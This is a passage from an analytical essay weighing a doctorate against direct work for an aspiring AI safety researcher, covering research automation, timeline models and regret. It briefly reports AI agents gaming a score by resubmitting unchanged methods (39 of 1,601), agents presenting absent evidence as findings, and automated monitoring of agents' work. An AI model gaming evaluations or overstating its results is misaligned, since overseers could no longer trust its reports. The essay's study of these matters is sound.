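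This option offers the student few jobs. The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI have 12 people between them, and as a beginner she would be competing with people like Engels. The field is growing. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and a fellowship can lead there, as it did for Michael Chen, but she shouldn't count on it for her first job.

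### Which questions suit which setting

| Research question | Best setting | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Can an inspection method find a flaw that researchers planted in a model? | University | Small or open-weight models are enough |
| Can anyone prove that a training method is safe under stated assumptions? | University | Needs time and freedom more than computing |
| What would a good test for a dangerous ability look like? | University or evaluator | Anyone can try it on released models |
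| Does a safeguard still work on the largest models? | Company | Needs computing power and unreleased models |
| When in training did a new model learn to deceive? | Company, or an evaluator with full access | Needs checkpoints and training data |
| Is a company's claim that its model is safe well founded? | Evaluator | Needs internal evidence and freedom to disagree |
| Is the whole approach of the leading companies mistaken? | University or independent nonprofit | An employer may not want the answer |

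The more a student trusts results from small models, the better the university looks in the table. If a method that works at 7 billion parameters usually works on the largest models too, four GPUs can answer many important questions. But if dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable systems, a doctoral student may spend years on a problem that only resembles the real one. She can get some evidence on this by running the same experiment on open-weight models of several sizes. If her method finds 90 per cent of the planted flaws in a small model, 70 per cent in a medium one and 40 per cent in the largest she can run, she has evidence that it works less well on larger models and a good reason to ask a company to try the next size up.

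## Will research training keep its value as AI takes over research tasks?

AI may take over much research work years before it becomes transformative. A student could then finish her doctorate before transformative AI arrives and still find that nobody needs a person for the work she trained to do. Skills she would learn in a job could lose their value in the same way. The value of either path depends partly on which research skills AI replaces first.

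### What AI already does inside the companies

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its research staff worked. But in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in to help at least once.

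High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and OpenAI says people still set the research priorities. The small share is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI measured output by the amount of text, and a plan is much shorter than the code that follows from it.

Anthropic rates its own automation on a scale from no AI involvement to no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude did large parts of the task under close direction or played a larger role. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

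Both companies measured themselves and used AI to do some of the grading. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of letting AI evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Staff impressions are no more reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff in which the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more doubtful, partly because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

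### Known faults and open questions

Experiments that compare AI with human researchers are better evidence. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw its score on several tests and tried again.

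Each method's score on a test was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40 to 70 per cent, for example, would have closed half the gap. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then gave 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, up to eight hours each to suggest ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unequal, because the agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault and saw every score, while the researchers supplied about four ideas per fault and never saw a result. But agents can make that many attempts because they cost only about $4 an hour in AI use, compared with $150 for a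 researcher.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that an experienced researcher's first idea adds little when the goal is to raise a known score. It doesn't show that human ideas are worthless, because the agents could abandon a human idea after giving it a fair try, and all of them read the same literature.

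Agents did much worse when they had no score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect new data that differ from a model's training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and rented GPUs. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

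The agents mostly failed at judgement. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests, then presented the lack of evidence as a finding. Neither used even half of its AI budget.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, a different company's model, gave similar results. The models may already be out of date, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to run the test again with newer ones.

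### Which skills may last

The two experiments suggest that AI replaces a research skill sooner when the results are easy to check. Coding comes first, because a program either works or fails, followed by running standard experiments and improving a known score. People may keep an advantage for longer in choosing a question, deciding what would count as an answer, and noticing when a project isn't making progress, because these are harder to check. Anthropic lists similar human strengths, with the qualifier "for now".

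Having ideas belongs on that list only with some qualification. Chen and colleagues' agents did fine without human ideas, and the reviewers in the other experiment said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. Those agents went wrong later, when they had to test the hypotheses properly. Chen and colleagues also found that methods tuned to a single test did not work well elsewhere, so someone had to choose a varied set of tests first, and in that study people chose them.

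Anthropic has also tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It asked several Claude models what they would do next, without showing them what followed. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred the model's choice 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026.

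The researcher had chosen badly at those moments. At 127 others, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If every decision were one of these two kinds, the researcher would have to choose badly about 68 per cent of the time for the April model to win half overall (0.68 × 64 + 0.32 × 20 ≈ 50). A good researcher probably chooses badly less often than that, but a beginner may not. AI could therefore surpass a student's judgement well before her adviser's, and she would need to improve faster than the models do.

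AI may also learn to judge finished research. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, an AI reviewer set up to help the agents rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If the reviewer can tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts to train better agents. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

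This evidence weakens one of the better arguments for a PhD, that it trains students to predict which methods will work. That skill loses value when a trial takes half an hour, because running 150 trials can replace a good prediction. It keeps more value when a trial takes weeks, as Chen and colleagues expect for faults that appear only when an agent works for days. Few doctoral students can run many experiments of that size, so automation may first devalue the kind of research taste that universities teach best.

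Somebody still has to notice when AI-produced safety research is wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and that people and agents could miss the same serious errors and become confident in a method that doesn't work. A doctorate may help, because the student spends years on one subject. The reviewers who rejected the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions. But if the errors are as hard to see as Bowkis and colleagues fear, even years of training may not be enough.

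### More use for judgement, or less time to use it

Automation could make a doctorate more valuable by making research judgement matter more. Suppose a project takes ten days, nine for coding and experiments and one for choosing the question and judging the result. If agents take over the nine days, a researcher can direct ten projects in the time she used to spend on one, so the quality of her judgement affects ten times as much research.

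In practice she would run out of money or computing power first. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outsiders pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. Hardly any doctoral student could spend that. She could still do some useful work with agents. Running five agents for 48 hours, as in Chen and colleagues' study, would cost $960 at $4 an hour each, plus the GPUs. An adviser's grant might cover that a few times a year.

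Agents would also let her test more of her own ideas. If they cut the time for each idea from the six months in Gleave's example to one month, a student working alone could test 60 ideas in five years instead of ten. Doctoral students would benefit too, but a mentor's quick verdict would be less of an advantage over working alone. The agents' results would have to be sound, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents gave up on ideas after tests too weak to be conclusive.

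The opposite argument is that her judgement may no longer be scarce when she graduates. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would be the spring of her first year. Rodriguez's *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety* bases its case for moving at once on an argument from Claire Zabel, who leads grantmaking for short timelines at the funder Coefficient Giving. If people have only one more year in which their work matters, and changing jobs takes three months, they have nine useful months left. Each month of delay uses up more than a tenth of those. The argument depends on the one-year assumption, and it also counts against spending that year as a trainee engineer.

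Automation makes a doctorate more valuable only if people remain better than AI at judgement well into the 2030s. If AI takes over the engineering in 2028 and the judgement in 2030, the student will be in her third year when the skill she is learning loses most of its value. If AI doesn't take over the judgement until 2040, she could have seven unusually productive years after graduating. In that case, though, she might do nearly as well in a job that involved deciding what agents should work on and checking what they produced. A job in which she mainly coded other people's plans would prepare her less well than a doctorate, and its value could fade sooner.

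### How beginners learn when agents do the simple tasks

Junior researchers have usually learned judgement by starting with small tasks. Anthropic says new employees typically start with tasks that someone else has specified, then choose how to reach a set goal, and eventually decide which problems are worth solving. Agents are now best at the first stage, so employers have less reason to pay beginners to do it.

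People also seem to ask each other for help less often. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' office hours for researchers with technical problems, and that one team stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee said that small favours make colleagues aware of each other, and that this is lost when people ask Claude instead. A beginner may well learn faster from an agent that answers at once, but a senior colleague who helps with broken code may also notice that the experiment isn't worth running.

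It is less clear whether safety organisations are hiring fewer juniors, because none seems to have published the numbers. Rodriguez says that these organisations want people who can direct their own work and already understand the field, and that many can't grow as fast as they need to because they can't find such people. This is consistent with falling demand for people who need instructions, but she gives no figures, and employers probably wanted self-directed people before they had AI agents.

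The large fellowships still admit people without a PhD. Chen did the study of automated researchers as an Anthropic fellow, and the work involved choosing tests, setting rules for the AI agents and catching those that broke them. This suggests what some junior research may become. Of 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 39 involved cheating, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

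Companies are automating much of the checking as well. At Anthropic, one monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records a week of agents' work for further automated review, and only about 50 of the most urgent cases reach a person, according to Mint. Jobs checking agents' work are therefore unlikely to replace all the junior jobs that agents take over.

A university has more reason than a company to let a beginner do a task slowly, since teaching is part of its purpose. But doctoral students also provide labour, and an adviser whose grant has shrunk may pay for AI agents instead of another student. Before accepting a place, an applicant can ask what first-year students now do themselves and what they leave to agents.

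She may also need different evidence of her ability when she applies for jobs. Rodriguez recommends side projects, but a working program is weaker evidence of its maker's skill now that an agent can write one. A more convincing project would show why she chose the question, which result would have changed her mind, and where she caught an agent's mistake.

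## How should years of delay be weighed against greater skill?

In early 2023 Alex Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, made a rough calculation for people facing this choice. He used a Metaculus forecast whose median date for AGI was July 2027, about four and a half years away. The forecast gave a 9 per cent chance that AGI had already arrived, a 91 per cent chance that it was still to come, and a 41 per cent chance that it would arrive after January 2029, six years away. Lawsen reasoned that if research after AGI is worthless, someone who delays her career by six years keeps 41/91 of its value, or 45 per cent. She breaks even if the delay makes her about 2.2 times as effective.

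That is a smaller loss than the median suggests, because the forecasters gave only a 7 per cent chance to 2027 itself and spread the rest across many other years.

Lawsen did the calculation partly to downplay its importance. He thought nobody could forecast AGI reliably, so people should spread their probabilities over a wider range of dates than Metaculus did. He expected personal fit to matter much more. PhDs differ in how much the supervisor directs and supports the student, how closely the research group works together, how many classes there are, and whether the job the student wants afterwards requires the degree. They can also be very hard emotionally, and he thought many people shouldn't do one whatever their timelines. Because a PhD often leads to a different career, the difference between the careers could easily outweigh the effect of a different forecast.

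One reader accepted most of this but argued that forecasts had been getting shorter for several years, so the ideal number of people doing PhDs had probably fallen. The reader suggested that short timelines raise the bar for personal fit. Lawsen doubted that anyone should allocate people by first deciding what share of the field should do each kind of work. But the bar is still useful for an individual's decision, and a simple model can estimate how high it is.

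### Finding the break-even point

Suppose the risk that transformative AI arrives is the same every year, however long people have already waited. Call that risk h. The chance that it has not arrived after t years is then e^(−ht), and h is 0.693 divided by the median number of years until arrival. Three more inputs describe the student's choice:

- D is the length of the doctorate, here 5.5 years.
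- f is what she contributes to AI safety during the doctorate, as a share of what she would have contributed in direct work over the same years.
- m is the skill multiplier, meaning her yearly research value after the doctorate divided by what she would have produced at that date after direct work.

Assume also that her research only matters before transformative AI arrives. Count the expected value of going straight into direct work as 1. A share e^(−hD) of that value comes from the years after the doctorate would have ended, and the rest, 1 − e^(−hD), comes from the years before. The doctorate is therefore worth f(1 − e^(−hD)) + m e^(−hD). Setting this equal to 1 and solving for m gives the break-even multiplier, at which the two routes have the same expected value:

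m = [1 − f(1 − e^(−hD))] / e^(−hD)

If the median time until transformative AI is ten years, h is 0.0693, hD is 0.381 and e^(−hD) is 0.683. If the student contributes nothing to safety during the doctorate, it has to make her 1/0.683, or about 1.5, times as productive to match direct work. If she contributes half as much as she would have in a job, it has to make her (1 − 0.5 × 0.317)/0.683, or about 1.2, times as productive.

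| Median time to arrival | Chance of arrival in any one year | Chance it comes after the doctorate | Break-even, f = 0 | Break-even, f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 21% | 28% | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 6 years | 11% | 53% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 7% | 68% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 20 years | 3% | 83% | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The six-year row is closest to the student's position, since about even odds of AI that could do most knowledge work by the end of 2032 means a median of six years from December 2026. The model assumes that the risk of such AI arriving is constant over time, so the median is still six years when she starts in September 2027 if it hasn't arrived by then. At f = 0.5, her break-even multiplier would be 1.2 if the probability by the end of 2032 were 30 per cent, and 2.0 if it were 70 per cent. Across the range of defensible forecasts, then, a doctorate in which she does a fair amount of safety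 research has to make her between a fifth better and twice as good to break even.

In this model, Lawsen and his critic could both sound right because shortening the median by five years matters more when the median is already short. Moving it from 25 years to 20 raises the break-even multiplier at f = 0 from 1.16 to 1.21, which hardly matters compared with the quality of a supervisor. Moving it from 10 years to 5 raises the multiplier from 1.5 to 2.1.

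The break-even multiplier also depends heavily on f. If she did as much for AI safety during the doctorate as she would have done in a job, f would be 1 and the break-even multiplier would be 1 whatever her timelines. As an example of useful work during a PhD, Lawsen mentioned Collin Burns, who had just produced a notable alignment paper in the second year of his doctorate. A commenter under Gleave's post gave the example of Stephen Casper, who did safety research throughout his PhD. Both are unusually good cases, chosen because their research was relevant to safety.

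Two of the model's assumptions are too simple, but the resulting errors mostly cancel out. The first is that she works forever if transformative AI never arrives. If she instead retires after 40 years, the break-even multiplier rises from 1.2 to 1.3 for a 20-year median and barely changes for shorter medians. The second is that all research after arrival is worthless, which Lawsen thought was probably wrong, especially for weaker definitions of AGI. If that research has any value, the doctorate looks better, because she would have more years to use the skills she gained.

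### Why the shape of the forecast matters

Lawsen's shortcut was to divide the chance that AGI arrives after the delay by the chance that it is still to come. This gives the same answer as the model at f = 0 if the risk is constant. It can be badly wrong for other forecasts because it considers whether any time is left after the delay but not how much.

Suppose the student knew that transformative AI would arrive in exactly ten years. The chance that it comes after a 5.5-year doctorate would be 100 per cent, so by Lawsen's method the delay would do no harm. But if she contributed nothing during the doctorate, she would need to be 10/4.5, or about 2.2, times as productive in the remaining 4.5 years to make up for the delay.

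The shortcut can also be too harsh on the doctorate. Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in three years or in 20. Lawsen's method halves the value of her career, which implies she needs a multiplier of 2. But in expectation, direct work would give her 11.5 useful years and the doctorate would leave her 7.25, so she needs a multiplier of only 1.6. If AI arrives in three years, the doctorate is useless, but she loses only three years of direct work.

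Gleave's argument about timing has the same gap. He thought it takes around five years to learn to lead research, which makes the training unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI within five years. With ten years, he wrote, there would be about five left to contribute. He published this in March 2024, according to his website, so the ten years would end in 2034, and a student who starts in 2027 would have seven of those years left.

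One commenter objected that "in ten years" and "within ten years" are different claims. If transformative AI will probably arrive within ten years, it might arrive in nine or in one, so the commenter concluded that people who believe this should probably start research as soon as possible. A second commenter replied that her research doesn't have to be useful in every possible world. If a PhD made it three times as good, which the second commenter found plausible because a few researchers produce most of the value, doing it for half as long could still be better.

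Neither of them argued from a full forecast, but the answer depends on the aspiring researcher's forecast. The next table uses Gleave's figure of five years of training.

| What "ten years" means | Expected useful years left after training | Break-even, f = 0 | Break-even, f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in exactly ten years | 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Arrival at any time in the next ten years, all equally likely | 1.25 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
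| Even chance by year ten, with constant risk | About 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The objection is right about the middle case. Someone who is sure that AI will arrive within the decade, but has no idea when, can expect 1.25 useful years after training instead of five. Even a threefold improvement wouldn't be enough if she did no safety research during training. But the commenter's own example, a half-life of ten years, is the bottom row, where the doctorate does better than under Gleave's assumption. The chance that AI arrives early reduces the benefit, but the chance that it takes 20 or 30 years increases it by more.

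Any argument for a doctorate therefore depends heavily on the chance that transformative AI arrives late. A student who accepts the forecasts for the next few years should also consider how likely it is to arrive in the 2040s. If she thinks it will almost certainly have arrived by 2037, her break-even multiplier is much higher than her median date alone suggests.

### Is a year of work worth more now than later?

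So far the model has treated a year of safety research as equally valuable whenever she does it. One of Lawsen's readers thought this was his most serious omission. The reader guessed that the number of people in AI safety was growing by more than 40 per cent a year, and might still be growing by 10 to 20 per cent a year when the danger came. An extra researcher makes less difference to a larger field. On this reader's estimate, a year of work in 2023 could be worth three to ten times as much as one a decade later. Research also has steps that must be done in order, so 100 people working for one year can't do what ten people could do in ten years.

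In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years later. He argued that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort. Going from 10 researchers to 100 then adds as much to the chance as going from 100 to 1,000. The value of one more year of work is therefore inversely proportional to the total work everyone will have done by the time AI arrives. If AI arrives soon, that total is small, so an extra year counts for more.

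Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates, and their medians were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that work for the early case was 1.5 times as well targeted, and that the later case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on the early case was about three times as valuable. He then built a model in which work attracts more work, so that a 1 per cent increase in effort today is still a 1 per cent increase decades later. In that model, work on the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early case.

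The estimates behind these results varied widely. One person thought the later case would get 1.4 times as much work, and another thought 30 times. In the first model, early work is 0.12 times as valuable with the lowest answer to each question and more than 150 times as valuable with the highest. The probabilities have also changed since 2015. If AI before 2035 is now as likely as AI in the following 50 years, both of his models favour the early case by a factor of at least three.

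There are also reasons to wait. In the 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord calls the main one nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see which work will help, so a researcher may spend ten years on the wrong part of the problem or on something others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done too early had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. Education was one of his exceptions, because someone who learns early in a career has more years to use what they learn, and general skills can still be useful if the danger takes a different form than expected.

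In 2014, Ord considered AI that might arrive 25 to 35 years later. He expected the best career advice to change over the coming decades, from building a movement, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work. Anyone who now expects transformative AI in six years is already at the last stage, where his argument for training early is weakest and his argument for waiting until the problem is clearer mostly no longer applies.

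Lawsen offered three more replies to his reader. Work done just before AGI arrives benefits from a much better picture of what AGI will look like. Research leads may become more valuable as the field grows, if most newcomers are juniors who need direction. And a doctorate replaces the most junior years of a career, when a person would have achieved least in a job.

The model can include these effects by making the value of work fall or rise each year. The following figures start from a median of six years and f = 0.5.

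| Change to the assumptions | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 |
| Work becomes 5 per cent more valuable with each year of waiting | 1.2 |
| Her first 5.5 years in a job are worth 60 per cent of later ones | 1.3 |
| Her research stops mattering two years earlier, because AI takes over her tasks | 1.8 |
| A year of work is worth 10 per cent more than the same work a year later | 2.1 |
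| A year of work is worth 20 per cent more than the same work a year later | 3.1 |

A 10 per cent yearly decline in the value of work weakens the case for a doctorate as much as shortening the median timeline from six years to a little over three. People argue a great deal about timelines and very little about how fast the field is filling up, although the second question may be just as important for this decision.

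### Leverage and planning for several dates

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if transformative AI arrives at a particular time. Many people in AI safety think short timelines have the most leverage, because fewer people will have worked on the problem and the danger is greater. They therefore plan as if transformative AI will arrive sooner than they expect.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, accepts those two points but adds that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one. The note compares worlds in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each date, two Forethought researchers estimated the chances that humanity would avoid extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, that people with good enough values would have some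 influence, and that these people would not go wrong afterwards. They multiplied these chances to estimate the value of a future without a takeover. It was about 30 to 50 per cent higher for 2035 than for 2027, mostly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power.

The short-timelines world is therefore the better target only if a person can reduce the risk of takeover by 30 to 50 per cent more there than in the long-timelines world. If she could cut the risk by one percentage point in a 2035 world, she would have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in a 2027 world. These figures don't account for how likely each world is, so she has to multiply by that probability separately.

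The threshold is less certain than it looks. The researchers' results for 2027 were 0.21 and 0.044, nearly five times apart, largely because one of them put the chance of good enough values at 57 per cent and the other at 16. Forethought says that short timelines could have come out ahead if the estimates had been made on a different day. It still considers it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should aim at short timelines, while donors should aim nearer to 2035. The student is in neither group. If AI research becomes fully automated at the end of 2027, she will have spent about six months in her first job.

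Leverage changes the break-even multiplier less than one might expect in cases like this. With an even chance that transformative AI arrives in three years or in 20, she needed a multiplier of 1.6 at f = 0. If each year of work is worth 1.5 times as much in the three-year world, she needs 1.7, and if it is worth five times as much, she needs 2.4. The effect is limited because she works for only three years in that world, all of them as a beginner.

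Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, suggested a more personal method in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*. He had seen people adopt short timelines and immediately abandon their other plans for projects that produce results quickly, often without the skills to contribute much to them. In his exercise, a person writes down how likely she thinks AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and what she would do if she were certain of each date. She then estimates how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe, multiplies that by the probability of its date, and works towards the plan with the highest result.

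Kidd wrote the post in half an hour, and his dates are now outdated. A student choosing in December 2026 might use 2029, 2034 and 2044 instead. The impact figures here are invented and use arbitrary units.

| Arrival | Her probability | Impact of direct work | Impact of a doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 35% | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2034 | 35% | 6 | 3 |
| 2044 | 30% | 10 | 14 |

If she were certain of 2029 or 2034, she would choose direct work, which scores 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 and 0.35 × 6 = 2.1. If she were certain of 2044, she would choose the doctorate, which scores 0.3 × 14 = 4.2. Following Kidd's steps literally, she should do the doctorate. But each plan also does some good if AI arrives on one of the other dates. Adding up all three rows gives 6.15 for direct work and 5.4 for the doctorate, so the total favors direct work. Kidd partly deals with this by suggesting that risk-averse people choose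 a plan that does some good on every date, or blend several plans. Adding up the rows would still be safer.

He also warned people against adjusting their probabilities to justify a plan they already like, and asked them to think about what would happen if everybody in the field used the same method. Readers worried more about the impact figures than the probabilities. One said that people who choose a PhD often claim they would have no impact if timelines were short, and thought they badly underestimated themselves, especially in governance and outreach. The same reader pointed out that small errors can change the answer. If someone would have eight times the impact in a long-timelines world but thinks short timelines are seven times as likely, the long plan comes out ahead by much less than the error in either number.

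There is a little evidence about how much a beginner can do quickly. Another of Kidd's readers knew of a few people who had contributed within their first year, though they generally had backgrounds in machine learning or AI. Someone in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reported that people, including some university students, often go from first engaging with the field to doing useful work in less than a year. Both are impressions about people who succeeded, so the student in the example should probably put a low but positive number in the 2029 row.

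### Whether everyone should bet on short timelines

*Broad Timelines* (Ord, March 2026) makes the best case for projects that take years. It lists completing a PhD, founding an organisation and writing a book among the things that can be very valuable after several years. In Ord's example, a book takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option before allowing for AI timelines takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for them, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one.

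The 80 per cent figure suits a book better than a doctorate, because a book has much of its effect soon after it comes out. A researcher's contribution builds up over the years she has left to work, so she also needs to count those years. Ord adds that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* agreed that people should spread their probabilities widely but still thought that most should focus on short timelines. The commenter gave about a 25 per cent chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five. That is close to constant risk, so the model applies directly, and a 5.5-year doctorate would need a multiplier of 2.1 at f = 0 or 1.6 at f = 0.5. The commenter also made an argument that the model doesn't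 include, which is that work aimed at short timelines tends to remain useful if AI takes longer, whereas work aimed at long timelines seems to help less if AI comes early. If so, three years on a safety team would prepare the student for slow AI progress better than half a doctorate would prepare her for fast progress. That is plausible for a job with good mentoring, but much less so for one in which she only carries out instructions.

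In his July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord accepted that work on short timelines is more concrete, more neglected and aimed at the period when society is least prepared. But he rejected blanket advice to do only what produces results within a year or two. He would rather have people specialise, with each researcher free to focus on one possible arrival date for transformative AI while the field as a whole prepares for several. This supports a doctorate for a student who is unusually well suited to one, because other people are already covering the next two years, but not for someone for whom it is merely acceptable.

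80,000 Hours has moved the other way, towards starting sooner. When it decided to concentrate on AI, it suggested that other people consider shortening the time before their own work has an impact. By late 2026, Rodriguez was asking listeners who thought they could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She based her case for urgency on Claire Zabel's calculation that, if only one year is left and changing jobs takes three months, waiting a month wastes 11 per cent of the remaining nine.

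The arithmetic is correct for a window that closes on a known date. If the risk of closing is constant and the median is one year, a month's delay loses about 6 per cent of the expected useful time. With a median of six years, it loses just under 1 per cent. Suppose instead that there is a 30 per cent chance that the window is one year and a 70 per cent chance that it is ten. A researcher who spends three months changing jobs can then expect about 85 useful months, so another month of waiting loses 1.2 per cent of them. If each month in the one-year case is worth ten times as much, the month of waiting loses 3.4 per cent of the expected value. That is still a good reason to apply this month rather than next, since she loses very little by applying early, but it is a weaker reason to give up a doctorate.

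Rodriguez addresses the appeal to people who already think superintelligence may be only a year or two away, and she discloses that Coefficient Giving, where Zabel works, is one of 80,000 Hours' largest funders. The advice can still be right for that audience. Someone who expects the window to close in 2027 should not start a doctorate that September. But after graduating in May, the student would have only about four useful months, because she would spend the summer getting oriented and start real work in September. She could do more in that case by spending part of her final year on a project with a safety researcher.

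### The inputs nobody has measured

The model's calculations are precise, but its inputs are not. Nobody cited in this debate has measured the skill multiplier, and the threefold figure from the discussion under Gleave's post is one person's guess at what is plausible. The mentoring studies don't compare a doctorate with a job. A study that did would need to follow similar people on both routes for ten years. The student would have to choose before it finished, and would probably have lived with most of the consequences by then.

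The fall in the value of labour is also a guess. The reader who put the growth of the field above 40 per cent a year gave no count of researchers. Forethought uses 10 to 25 per cent for the past growth of the effective altruism community, which many people in AI safety come from, but that is a different group and its growth may not continue. More people also reduce the value of her work by the same percentage only if they could do the same work, and a hundred new engineers might make a good research lead more valuable.

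The student can estimate f better than anyone else, because it depends on the offers she gets. If a professor who works on AI safety accepts her and she could start a relevant project in her first spring, 0.7 might be reasonable, after allowing for courses and teaching. With a median of six years, she would then need to come out 1.3 times as productive as the job would have made her, or 1.7 times if a year of work is worth 10 per cent more than the same work a year later. If her only offer is in computer graphics, f is close to zero and those figures rise to 1.9 and 3.2. If she knows a graduate of either lab and someone who spent the same years on a company team, she could get a crude estimate of m by asking both what they can do now that they couldn't do when they started.

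## What is lost if the forecast or the personal fit proves wrong?

The break-even model averages over all the dates when transformative AI might arrive, but the student will experience only one of them. Decision theorists define regret as the difference between what a choice achieved and what the best choice would have achieved, given how things turned out. A sensible choice can still lead to large regret if transformative AI arrives on a date that seemed unlikely.

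### One fast case and one slow case

Suppose a student contributes half as much to AI safety during a 5.5-year doctorate as she would have in a job, and 1.5 times as much afterwards. One unit is a year of direct work, and only work done before transformative AI arrives counts.

If transformative AI arrives four years after she starts, direct work gives 4 units and the unfinished doctorate gives 0.5 × 4 = 2. If it arrives after 20 years, direct work gives 20 units and the doctorate gives 24.5, made up of 0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75 while she studies and 1.5 × 14.5 = 21.75 afterwards.

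| Choice | AI arrives after 4 years | AI arrives after 20 years | Largest regret | Largest regret as a share of the best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 2 | 24.5 | 2 units | 50% |
| Direct work | 4 | 20 | 4.5 units | 18% |

A cautious person might pick the option whose worst regret is smallest. That is the doctorate if she measures regret in units, and direct work if she measures it as a share of what she could have achieved. Measuring in units treats a year of work as equally valuable in the fast and slow cases, while measuring in shares treats a year in the fast case as about six times as valuable (24.5 divided by 4). If a year in the fast case is more than 2.25 times as valuable as one in the slow case, direct work has the smaller worst regret in units too.

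Neither version accounts for how likely each case is. On these numbers, the doctorate has the higher expected value unless she puts the chance of the fast case above 69 per cent. Expected value is a better basis for the decision, but the regrets still show how much she stands to lose. Her own feelings may be a poor guide to that loss, because an abandoned thesis is easier to picture than the better researcher she might have become.

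The two dates are only examples. With the same inputs, direct work comes out ahead if AI arrives within 11 years of a September 2027 start, and the doctorate comes out ahead if it arrives later. The doctorate's largest loss, 2.75 units, occurs if AI arrives around the time she finishes, in March 2033. Direct work's regret grows in units the longer AI takes, but it never exceeds a third of the best result.

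The fast case may also be worse for the doctorate than the table shows. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, Lawsen pointed out that if AGI arrives soon, it will probably be because companies scaled up something like today's best models, which are harder to study from a university. If she could contribute only a quarter as much during a PhD as in a job, the doctorate would yield 1 unit in the fast case and her regret would be 3 units, or 75 per cent of what the job would yield.

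### What happened to the forecast of early 2023

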